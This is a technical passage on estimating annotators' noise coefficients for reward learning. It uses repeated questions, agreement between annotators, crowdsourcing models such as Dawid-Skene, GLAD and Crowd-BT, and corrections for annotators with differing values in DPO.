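| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 72% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 89% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.9 |

In an earlier example, a person answered ten unrelated questions once each, and the answers gave no information about β because all ten could have been right. Asking each question twice solves this problem. If the two answers match on eight of the ten questions, the most likely p is 0.89, so β is about 2.1 if every gap is 1.

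The consistency rate for a pair gives only the product βΔ. Someone with a β of 1 who compares options 2.2 apart is 82% consistent, and so is someone with a β of 4.4 who compares options 0.5 apart. To compare two people or two interfaces, the researcher has to use the same pairs for both, and estimating an absolute β still requires knowing the gap between the options.

Even on the same pairs, low consistency may only mean that a person finds the options equally good. High consistency is easier to interpret. Dana, the annotator who disliked detail, had an estimated β of −2.5 under the group's reward. But Dana would answer that question the same way 98.7% of the time, which suggests different tastes rather than carelessness.

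Averaging consistency over easy and hard pairs makes people look too accurate. Suppose a person guesses on half the pairs and is always right on the other half. Their accuracy and consistency rate are both 75%, but the formula converts that consistency rate to an accuracy of 85%. Grouping pairs of similar difficulty before applying the formula gives a better estimate.

### Comparing annotators on one common pair

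In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study a learner that must decide when to ask for feedback and whom to ask. The learner needs each teacher's β, so they show how to estimate it from repeated answers to a single pair. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, their Theorem 6.1 gives

β̂ = ln(1/P − 1).

This is the teacher's log-odds of picking the better item, which equals βΔ. If the teachers share one reward, the ratio of their estimates from the same pair gives the ratio of their coefficients, as with Ana and Ben. If Δ is known, dividing the log-odds by Δ gives β.

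Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated teachers with coefficients of 0.01 and 1. They ran 1,000 steps of random actions, estimated both coefficients, and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. Over 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061. They call this accurate, but its square root is about 0.25, which is 25 times the noisy teacher's true coefficient of 0.01. The rescaling also sets one of the two estimates to exactly 1, and if the average includes that estimate, the typical error for the other teacher is even larger.

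The procedure can therefore distinguish a reliable teacher from a nearly random one, but not a teacher with a β of 0.01 from one with a β of 0.2. With a gap of 1, a teacher with a β of 0.01 picks the better item 50.25% of the time, and estimating this β with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 160,000 answers. A learner rarely needs such precision, because it should give almost no weight to a teacher with either value.

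Freedman and colleagues also applied the formula to a simulated vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were three kinds of COVID-19 test. They treated each test's sensitivity, the share of infections it detects, as its probability of ranking a healthy patient above an infected one. This gave coefficients of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test.

If the gap between the two patients is 1, these coefficients correspond to sensitivities of 59%, 79% and 93%. But in the trial, having no symptoms is worth 8 and having a fever is worth 0.5, a gap of 7.5. With that gap, even the survey would be right 94% of the time at a coefficient of 0.36. The ratios between the tests' coefficients do not depend on the unit, but the absolute values make sense only with the gap used to estimate them. Sensitivity also leaves out false alarms, which would affect a real comparison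 between a healthy patient and an infected one.

### How often people reverse their choices

In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone noted that people who compare the same two lights several times do not always pick the same one as brighter, and he ranked the lights by how often people picked each one. As Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee applied this idea to money in an experiment published in 1951.

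Mosteller and Nogee's subjects were ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen. Each saw a poker-dice hand and could bet 5 cents on beating it with a roll of five dice, for a prize of up to $5.07. Mosteller and Nogee offered the same bets repeatedly, and if a subject accepted a bet about half the time, they treated that subject as indifferent between taking and refusing it.

Later experiments mostly used choices between two lotteries. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, credits Hey and Orme's 1994 study with pioneering the design. The experimenter usually pays out one randomly selected choice, so people have a reason to take every choice seriously. Hey and Orme (1994) and Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) repeated each choice only once, so their data could not show how consistency develops over many rounds.

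In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey (2001) gave people the same choices in five rounds, in random order. Some people's choices became less noisy with repetition, while others' stayed noisy. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) followed this up in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*. In one experiment, 155 people made each of 47 choices four times in a single session. In another, 28 people made each of 72 choices 12 times over three days within a week.

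There is much less evidence for language-model preference data, because developers rarely ask an annotator the same question twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* makes this point about the most widely used datasets. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Ten of the 87 participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases.

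| Study | What people judged | Consistency rate | Implied p | Implied βΔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | Lotteries, in adjacent rounds | 89.8% | 95% | 2.9 |
| Spicer and colleagues | Lotteries, in one session | 80.7% | 89% | 2.1 |
| Spicer and colleagues | Lotteries, over a week | 76.0% | 86% | 1.8 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot answers, after three days | 68.0% | 80% | 1.4 |

The pairs, delays and people all differ between rows, so the rows do not show that people judge chatbots less carefully than lotteries. The last row is also imprecise. Its 95% interval for the consistency rate runs from about 57% to 78%, which corresponds to a βΔ between 0.8 and 1.9, and the true interval is wider because the 75 answers came from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch, so a forced choice would probably have given a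 higher rate.

People who had called one answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The Boltzmann model predicts this pattern, but with so few repeated comparisons the difference could be due to chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* evaluates its reward model only on the stronger preferences. Applying the formula to 73.9% gives a p of 85%, so even a model that always picked the answer each person really preferred would match only about 85% of their choices. The paper's model matched 72.8%, about 12 points below that maximum.

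The PRISM dataset contains a few accidental repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. If a rival answer had scored 70, the preference between the two would have flipped. The analysis concentrated on repeats with different scores, so it does not show how often annotators are consistent.

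#### Consistent is not the same as correct

In both experiments by Spicer and colleagues, people became more consistent with practice, but in the single-session experiment they also became slightly less likely to pick the lottery with the higher expected value. They increasingly chose the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, a simple rule that is easy to apply consistently. An annotator who learns to pick the longer answer would likewise become more consistent without judging quality any better. A reward model fitted to those choices would learn to reward length, with a high β.

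This makes it hard to justify weighting annotators by consistency alone, as *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) does when it combines people's opinions about what a robot should do. Every participant sees the same 20 of the 1,800 scenarios a second time and may select several actions in each. Repeating the same scenarios for everyone makes the comparison fair, but the scoring can matter as much as the choice of scenarios. Suppose a score counts every action a person treated the same way both times, including those they never selected. Someone who picks one of ten actions at random each time would then score 82% on average, because most actions go unselected both times.

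#### Separating noise from disagreement

Repeating a question is particularly useful when people may want different things. True-and-error models, developed by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and colleagues, assume that a person has a true preference and sometimes picks the other option by mistake. If the error rate is e, the person reverses their answer on a repeat with probability 2e(1 − e), which is the consistency formula with e = 1 − p.

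Suppose 60% of a group prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone makes a mistake 10% of the time. Then 58% of all answers are for A. Fitting a model with one shared reward to these answers gives a βΔ of 0.3, which would mean that people choose almost at random. But if each person answers the question twice, their two answers match 82% of the time, which gives a βΔ of 2.2, because individuals are fairly reliable even though they disagree with each other.

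### When the two answers are not independent

The formula assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement with the same p. The most obvious way this can fail is that people remember their first answer. In *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), participants accidentally labelled 190 samples several times. The researchers analysed only the first two answers to each sample, because they thought participants had probably memorised their answers by the third time.

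If a person remembers and repeats their earlier answer with probability m, the consistency rate becomes

c = m + (1 − m)(p² + (1 − p)²).

Someone with a p of 0.8 who remembers and repeats half their answers will give the same answer twice 84% of the time instead of 68%. The usual formula would then give a βΔ of 2.3, when the true value is 1.4.

An annotator who always picks the answer on the left out of habit will also seem perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will reverse every answer if the order is swapped. If answers are independent and p is constant, the consistency rate can fall below 50% only by chance, so a rate well below 50% suggests such a habit.

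Practice and fatigue change p between rounds. If p is 0.7 in the first round and 0.9 in the second, the answers match 66% of the time, and the formula gives a p of 0.78, which describes neither round. A third round solves this for pairs of similar difficulty. Writing c₁₂ for the consistency rate between rounds 1 and 2, and so on,

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1) / (2c₂₃ − 1).

Agreement rates of 66% between rounds 1 and 2, 66% between rounds 1 and 3, and 82% between rounds 2 and 3 give a p of 0.7 for round 1. Swapping the round numbers in the formula gives 0.9 for each of the other two. The three rounds must still be independent, and the person's underlying preference must stay the same.

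The questions just before a repeat seem to matter less. Wilcox gave 204 people 100 choices, with 12 pairs of lotteries appearing twice, 50 choices apart. The choice just before each pair was designed so that most people would take the riskier lottery on one occasion and the safer lottery on the other. This preceding choice had no significant effect on the next one. Spicer and colleagues likewise found that keeping the questions in the same order did not make answers more consistent. However, Wilcox's test relies on people having forgotten their first answer to each pair, which is also the main assumption behind using repeated questions.

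Spicer and colleagues also found that consistency fell as the distance between rounds grew. The cause could be fading memory, or preferences that drift over time, so that nearby answers share a mood or strategy. Longer spacing reduces the effects of memory but gives preferences more time to change.

### People who vary their answers on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) raise a more basic objection in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, which is that people may want to give different answers to the same question. They gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries, then repeated them without warning and spaced the repetitions apart. Later, the students saw seven of these choices three times in a row, with instructions telling them about the repetition.

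When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% still did when the repeats came in a row, although they could hardly have forgotten their answer or learned anything new. In a later questionnaire, 79% of those who had changed answers between consecutive repeats gave deliberate reasons, typically hedging or diversification. When the experimenters offered to flip a coin for a small fee, 29% of the students accepted at least once.

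Nearly all the changes came in four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. On each of these, between 39% and 51% of students did not give the same answer all three times. If answers are independent and a student gives their more likely answer with probability p, this share is 3p(1 − p), so an average of 46% implies a p of about 0.81 and a consistency rate of about 70%. If every student had answered with these probabilities, about 91% would have changed their answer at least once, close to the observed 90%. The figures for distant repeats therefore look much like ordinary noise, but ordinary noise has trouble explaining the figures for repeats in a row.

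Agranov and Ortoleva also found that differences in expected utility did little to explain which questions people answered inconsistently. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) trace this finding to the choice of questions. The hard questions had very small utility differences, the easy ones had large differences, and none were in between, so labelling the questions as hard or easy in the analysis left almost nothing for the utility differences to explain. Without this explanation, the finding would be a serious problem for the Boltzmann model, which links errors to the reward gap.

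Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 37 test pairs, mostly of intermediate difficulty, and used 20 other pairs to estimate each person's utilities. People were less consistent when the options were closer in utility, as the Boltzmann model predicts. The same people could also ask for a random choice between two lotteries at no cost. If inconsistency were a way of randomising, the frequencies in their repeated choices should have matched the random mixtures they asked for, but they differed significantly. In another experiment, where flipping a coin cost money, people did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did.

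By contrast, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* that most people knowingly left some choices to a computer. But randomising was free in that study and picking a specific option cost a little money, so someone who was nearly indifferent would have saved money by randomising. The results differ partly because the studies charged for opposite things.

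People clearly do vary their answers on purpose, but the evidence suggests this is a minor cause of reversals when repeats are far apart and unannounced. Annotators may also have less reason to hedge than people choosing lotteries, since annotators' pay usually doesn't depend on which answer they pick. The risk is greatest when a researcher announces that a question will appear several times in a row. An annotator who finds two answers equally good may then alternate between them, which gives a consistency rate far below 50%.

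### Designing the repeats

To address these problems, the researcher can hide the repeats among new questions, wait at least a few days before asking a question again, and swap the order of the options. People whose β will be compared should all get the same pairs. The researcher should not pick pairs because they provoked strong preferences the first time, since answers to those pairs are likely to match.

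A researcher can also disguise some repeats by changing names or details that should not affect the preference. Comparing these with exact repeats gives an estimate of how often people answer from memory. If exact repeats match 84% of the time and disguised ones 68%, the formula above implies that people remember about half their answers. The disguise must not change the reward gap, which is easier to ensure for a robot's path than for a medical answer.

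The number of repeats needed depends on how close the options are. For n questions asked twice, the standard error of βΔ is approximately

√(c(1 − c)/n) / (2(2p − 1)p(1 − p)).

The table gives the n needed for a standard error of 0.2, or a 95% interval of about ±0.4.

| Picks the better option | βΔ | Consistency rate | Questions to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 52% | 677 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 58% | 216 |
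| 80% | 1.4 | 68% | 148 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 82% | 178 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 90.5% | 294 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 98% | 1,289 |

The best questions are ones people get right 80% to 90% of the time. At 90%, estimating βΔ from repeats takes only about 28% more answers than it would if the researcher knew which option was better. At 60%, it takes 13 times as many as it would with that knowledge, because people give the same answer twice only 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from random answers.

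These numbers apply to one person, or to a group that the researcher treats as having the same βΔ. Few annotators would answer 150 questions twice, so a separate estimate for each annotator usually needs partial pooling. For estimating a group average, 15 repeats from each of ten people are better than 150 from one person, who may be unusual.

### Response times

How long a person takes to decide also carries information about noise, and again the researcher does not need to know the rewards. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, a person decides once the evidence for one option reaches a limit a, and β is 2a. Combining the average decision time T with the consistency rate gives

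a² = T · βΔ / (2√(2c − 1)),

where βΔ comes from the consistency formula. This separates the two people who were both 82% consistent, one with a β of 1 and a gap of 2.2, and the other with a β of 4.4 and a gap of 0.5. If time is in seconds, the model predicts that they take 0.18 and 3.5 seconds on average.

The separation requires a fixed scale, set here by assuming that the random fluctuations in the evidence have a variance of 1 per second for everyone. If one person's evidence fluctuates more, or they notice only half the difference between the options, the formula will give the wrong β and gap. The separation also requires each person to keep the same limit throughout, but people may become less cautious when tired or rushed.

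Some evidence suggests that decision times reflect how close the options are. In a pilot study, Agranov and Ortoleva found that people decided quickly on questions where most of them agreed and slowly on questions that split them almost evenly. Xing's data on judging angles, described earlier, showed the same pattern in a task where the gaps between options were known.

With language models, the main difficulty is measuring T. Reading two 300-word answers at 240 words a minute takes about two and a half minutes, so differences in reading speed can easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time. Using short answers, or starting the timer once the person has finished reading, would help.

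Response times are easier to use as a check on whether annotators remember a question. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that the drift-diffusion model predicts faster answers when a question is repeated in a row, if people gather no new evidence for the repeats. If an annotator takes 20 seconds over a close comparison and two seconds over its repeat a few days later, they have probably recognised the question, and the researcher should not count a matching answer as an independent judgement.

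## Inferring the coefficient from agreement between annotators

Few annotators see the same question twice, but projects often give one question to several people. If two people have the same preferences, one of them must be wrong whenever their answers differ, so the agreement rate also measures noise.

### From agreement rates to accuracies

Suppose two people pick the better option with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and make their mistakes independently. Their answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

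a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) uses this formula to estimate workers' error rates without an answer key. It can be rearranged as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

When the two accuracies are equal, this is the consistency formula for one person who answers twice. One agreement rate cannot determine both accuracies if they differ. For example, two people who agree 74% of the time could have accuracies of 90% and 80%, or 100% and 74%.

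A third person settles the matter. Say that Eva and Finn agree on 74% of questions, Eva and Gus on 66%, and Finn and Gus on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two numbers that involve Eva and dividing by the third cancels Finn and Gus:

(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Eva's accuracy is therefore 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Finn and 70% for Gus. If every question has the same reward gap, the annotators' coefficients are proportional to the log-odds of their accuracies.

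| | Accuracy | βΔ | β relative to Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 90% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Finn | 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gus | 70% | 0.85 | 1 |

The three annotators need not all answer the same questions, as long as each pair has enough in common. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, so we also have to assume that most annotators do better than chance. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) first estimates the size of each worker's reliability, then its sign, which is positive if the worker does better than chance.

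How well the method works depends heavily on the annotators' accuracy. Estimating one person's accuracy takes about 1.4 times as many questions as it would with an answer key if all three annotators are right 90% of the time, and 19 times as many if they are right 60% of the time. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) proves an upper limit on the error that depends on the inverse fifth power of the smallest 2p − 1, so the limit rises 32-fold when the weakest annotator's accuracy drops from 70% to 60%. Adding annotators improves the estimate. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) splits a worker's colleagues into pairs, applies the three-person method with each pair, and combines the estimates.

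Inferring accuracy from agreement assumes that people share a ranking, their mistakes are independent and the questions are equally hard. Shared mistakes are particularly difficult to notice. Suppose people are 90% accurate on most questions, but a fifth of the questions contain a fluent wrong answer that 90% of people prefer. Any two people agree 82% of the time on both kinds of question, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90%, although their actual accuracy is 74%.

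### When some questions are harder than others

Like the formula for repeated answers, this one gives misleading estimates when easy and hard questions are mixed. If half the questions are ties and the other half are obvious, two people agree 75% of the time, and the formula gives a βΔ of 1.8, which is too high for the ties and too low for the obvious questions.

Adding a third annotator does not show whether half the questions are ties or all are equally hard with annotators who are 85% accurate. In both cases, each pair agrees on 75% of questions. All three annotators also agree on 62.5% of questions in both cases, because the pairwise rates determine the three-way rate. A fourth annotator makes the cases distinguishable, because four annotators split two against two on 19% of questions if half are ties, but on only 9% if all are equally hard.

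Mixing easy and hard questions also makes annotators look more alike than they are. Suppose Eva, Finn and Gus are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of the original questions, and we add an equal number of obvious ones that all three get right. Agreement rises to 87% between Eva and Finn, 83% between Eva and Gus, and 81% between Finn and Gus. The formula then estimates Eva's coefficient as 1.5 times Gus's, down from 2.6 times on the original questions.

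An agreement rate still sets limits on how accurate people are. If two people are equally reliable on each question and never more likely to be wrong than right, their average accuracy is at least the agreement rate and at most the formula's answer. An agreement rate of 75% therefore means an average accuracy between 75% and 85%.

### Constant error rates and Boltzmann coefficients

The best-known method of this kind predates reward learning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make errors in patient records when the true answers are unknown. The algorithm starts from a guess about the true answers, such as the majority answer. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to recompute the probability of each possible answer, and repeats both steps until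 the estimates converge.

In the second step, answers from people with low error rates count for more. If Eva says A while Finn and Gus say B, Eva's answer multiplies the odds on A by 9, and the other two divide them by 4 and by 2.33. The probability that A is correct is then 49%, so Eva's answer counts almost as much as the other two combined.

In this model, the error rate doesn't depend on how easy the question is, whereas in a Boltzmann model errors become rarer as the reward gap grows. *Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, introduces a model called GLAD that accounts for difficulty. In GLAD, the log-odds that a person labels an image correctly are the person's ability multiplied by the image's easiness. This is the Boltzmann model with ability as β and easiness as the size of the reward gap, so its scale also needs an anchor. The paper uses priors centred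 on 1 for ability and for the logarithm of easiness.

GLAD is also more flexible than a reward model. It gives each image an independent easiness, whereas in a reward model the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C determine the gap between A and C.

In a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half easy and half hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. Good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%. The GLAD paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but majority voting would then almost never be wrong. Its 11.2% error is about what one would expect from a ratio of 1 to 25, so the simulation probably shows how well each method finds about two good labellers among the 50.

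Whitehill and colleagues also asked online workers to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority voting agreed with them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Whitehill and colleagues did not run Dawid and Skene's method on these photographs, so the result supports weighting people by ability but does not show whether modelling difficulty helped.

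#### Crowd-BT

For comparisons, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined a reward model with an error rate for each annotator. Crowd-BT gives annotator k a number η, the probability of reporting the preference that the logistic curve generates instead of its opposite:

P(A over B) = η · σ(Δ) + (1 − η) · σ(−Δ).

In Crowd-BT, an annotator with η = 1 follows the ordinary logistic curve, one with η = 0.5 guesses at random, and one with η near 0 reverses the answers. Setting η = 0.95 for everyone gives the formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which assumes that 10% of answers are random. Crowd-BT in effect estimates a separate random-answer rate for each annotator.

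An annotator who is right 80% of the time when the reward gap is 2 has a β of 0.69 in the Boltzmann model and an η of 0.89 in Crowd-BT.

| Model | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Boltzmann coefficient | 53% | 80% | 98% |
| Crowd-BT | 54% | 80% | 89% |

Crowd-BT behaves like the Boltzmann model on close questions and like a model with a constant error rate on easy ones. The difference matters most when someone gets an easy question wrong. At a gap of 6, the Boltzmann model gives odds of 64 to 1 against such a mistake, and Crowd-BT gives about 8 to 1. A few accidental wrong answers on easy questions will therefore lower the estimate of a person's β much more than the estimate of their η.

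Chen and colleagues tested this on 12,728 judgements of the reading passages that Shejole and colleagues later reused. The best version of Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.6% for a model with a separate scale for each annotator, which is the same as a separate β, and 68.2% for one that treated all annotators alike. In the later fits by Shejole and colleagues, Crowd-BT's advantage over separate coefficients was 0.4 points instead of 1.2, so the fitting method seems to matter about as much as which model is right.

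Their simulations also cover the case where most people are wrong. With an average η of one third, Crowd-BT ranked only 11% of pairs correctly when it started by assuming that every annotator was perfect, almost reversing the true order. Starting instead from each annotator's score on five questions with known answers raised this to 90%. Without an expert, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a question's answer as known if more than ten people answered it and at least 90% of them agreed. This would not help when most people are wrong, because it assumes the majority is right.

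### Agreement in language-model data

Annotators of language model outputs agree much less often than Eva and Finn would on obvious questions. Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three papers that shaped RLHF: Stiennon and colleagues (2020) on summaries, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) on following instructions, and Bai and colleagues (2022) on a helpful and harmless assistant. The table converts the two ends of that range into values of the coefficient, assuming the people in each comparison are equally reliable.

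| Agreement rate | Accuracy if all questions are equally hard | βΔ in that case | Accuracy if every question is a tie or obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 1.1 | 63% |
| 77% | 87% | 1.9 | 77% |

As with consistency rates, these accuracies limit how well a reward model can score on a test. With 77% agreement, a perfect model would match a single annotator's label 77% to 87% of the time. A reward model that scores 75% could be nearly perfect or have much room to improve, depending on how many of the comparisons are close. These agreement rates come from comparing answers by models that are several years old. If both answers in a comparison are now usually good, the gaps in quality may be smaller, and agreement could fall even if annotators are just as careful.

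#### What different labels do to the coefficient

Developers who collect several answers per question have to turn them into a training label, and the method they choose changes the coefficient. Suppose three annotators share a reward and each picks A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.

| Training label | Log-odds of A in the labels | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's answer | 1.0 | 100% |
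| Share of votes for A (a soft label) | 1.0 | 100% |
| Majority's answer | 1.5 | 100% |
| Unanimous answers only | 3.0 | 41% |

A soft label does not change the coefficient, because its loss equals the average loss from counting each vote separately. Using only the labels on which all three annotators agree triples the coefficient. The odds of all three picking A rather than all three picking B are the product of the individual odds, so the log-odds add.

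An ordinary reward model can absorb a factor of 3 by learning larger rewards, but in DPO, switching from single to unanimous labels without adjusting the coefficient moves the language model three times as far from its reference, measured by the log-ratio between A and B.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) applies that adjustment to people who want different things. If one person from each of n groups answers the same question and they all agree, the log-odds of their shared answer equal n times the groups' average reward gap. Multiplying the coefficient in the loss by n therefore recovers the average.

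They tested this on chatbot answers with three simulated groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Their reward model agreed with the groups' average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, versus 89.6% for a model trained on one random person's answer per pair. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

The comparison favors the method because, for every pair, the researchers drew new answers from the three groups until all three agreed, so each label used at least three answers and often many more. Real annotators who disagree about a pair would mostly still disagree if asked again, and the developer would have to discard that pair. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three groups, any DPO-style loss guaranteed to find the best policy for the average reward must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. They suggest training a reward model for each group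 and averaging the results instead.

### When people want different things

The main objection to using agreement is that people may disagree because their values differ. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of answers favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. Three people who never make a mistake can produce these numbers if their rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B.

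No single reward function fits this cycle of preferences, so a reward model does best by scoring all three options equally. The annotators then appear to choose at random, with a βΔ of 0, even though each of them would give the same answer every time they were asked the same question.

Shirali and colleagues prove in general that a mixture of people who each follow the Boltzmann model need not follow it as a group. Under a single Boltzmann model, the product of the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must equal the product of the probabilities of the three opposite choices. In the circle, the first product is 30% and the second is 4%.

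A mixture can also break this rule by too little to notice. In an example from their proof, one person values three options at 1, 2 and 3, and another values them at 1, 2 and 4. The log-odds of choosing the second option over the first and the third over the second add up to 2.42, while the log-odds of choosing the third over the first are 2.40. Detecting that difference would take a very large dataset, so a good fit to the Boltzmann model is weak evidence that people share a reward.

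The amount of disagreement a reward model has to fit also depends on what it can represent. If it represents two options identically, it doesn't have to fit people's conflicting preferences between them. Dong and colleagues prove that richer representations reduce one kind of error but expose more circular preferences. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and sushi, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

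#### Noise can change the ranking

With one shared reward, a wrong but constant β only rescales the result. With mixed values, the annotators' β can change which option comes first. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups with these rewards:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

DPO ranks options by how often they win against the others in the data. If everyone has a β of 1 and the data cover all pairs equally, X wins 53.6% of its comparisons and Y wins 51.1%, so DPO puts X first. If everyone's β is 0.5, X wins 52.0% and Y wins 53.4%, so DPO puts Y first. Y is also the best option on average.

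The noisier annotators lead to the better answer because mistakes reveal the size of a reward gap, as Barnett and colleagues explained. At a β of 1, people nearly always choose the option they prefer whether the gap is 5 or 6, so both gaps produce nearly the same votes.

Collecting more anonymous answers does not help, because different groups of annotators can produce the same vote share. If A gets 73% of the votes, everyone may pick A 73% of the time, for an average log-odds of 1, or half the people may pick it 98% of the time and the other half 48%, for an average of 1.9. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from such data.

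*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that identifying the mix of annotator types requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons. A ranking helps because it links several choices by the same person. In the circle above, rankings would reveal three people with firm but different opinions.

### Combining repeats with agreement

Repeated questions can tell noise from differences in values, as an earlier example with a group split 60 to 40 showed. Comparing them with agreement between people also measures how much the people differ. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen person picks A, which may vary from person to person. If c is the average consistency rate on that question and a is the agreement rate between two different people, then

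c − a = 2 × the variance of p between people.

The table applies this to one question.

| Group | Consistency rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A and errs 10% of the time | 82% | 82% |
| Everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 58% of the time | 51% | 51% |
| 60% prefer A, 40% prefer B, and nobody errs | 100% | 52% |
| 60% prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone errs 10% of the time | 82% | 51% |

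The last group, from that example, votes 58% for A, like the second group, and has the same agreement rate. The two groups can be distinguished only by the repeats.

Unlike the formulas for accuracy, this one still holds when some questions are easy and others are hard. Because it holds for each question, it also holds for the averages, so c − a is twice the average variance. The researcher only has to measure both rates on the same questions.

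People who share a ranking but differ in reliability also create a gap between the two rates, but a limited one. Suppose everyone picks the better option at least half the time, and A gets a share m of the votes, where m is at least half. Then the gap cannot exceed 2(m − ½)(1 − m), which is about 7 points for a share of 58%. The last group's gap is 31 points, so some of its members must prefer B.

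A project could run this check by giving each of 200 questions to two people and asking one of them again a week later, for 600 answers. With numbers like those of the last group, the standard error of the gap between the two rates would be about 4 points. People who remember their first answer raise the consistency rate, which makes noise look like a difference in values, so the precautions for repeated questions apply here too. The check also misses any bias that everybody shares, because such a bias leaves both rates high.

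Shirali and colleagues propose a corrected version of DPO that uses such data in training. It uses pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, then allows for that variation when predicting votes. The two answers in a pair can be to different questions. In a small simulation with three groups, the correction moved the policy towards the options with the best average reward, which ordinary DPO had missed.

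The correction relies on an approximation that is most accurate when people differ only slightly. In the last group in the table, the true variance of βΔ is 4.6, but the formula gives 2.7. This may partly explain why Shirali and colleagues got better results by making the correction stronger than it should be according to their theory.

When people disagree about values, someone has to decide how to combine their rewards. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward but call the choice a social and policy question. Estimating that average requires knowing each person's β, because choices reveal only β multiplied by reward. Suppose half the annotators have a β of 2 and prefer A by 1, while the other half have a β of 1 and prefer B by 1.5. The average reward favours B by 0.25. A learner that sets every β to 1 estimates reward differences (A minus B) of 2 and −1.5, so its average favours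 A by 0.25.

More careful annotators therefore get more influence over the result, even though nobody chose to give it to them. Consistency rates cannot correct this, because they also depend only on the product βΔ. The developer has to choose an anchor for each person, such as by giving everyone's reward weights the same length, and that choice determines how much each person's preferences count.
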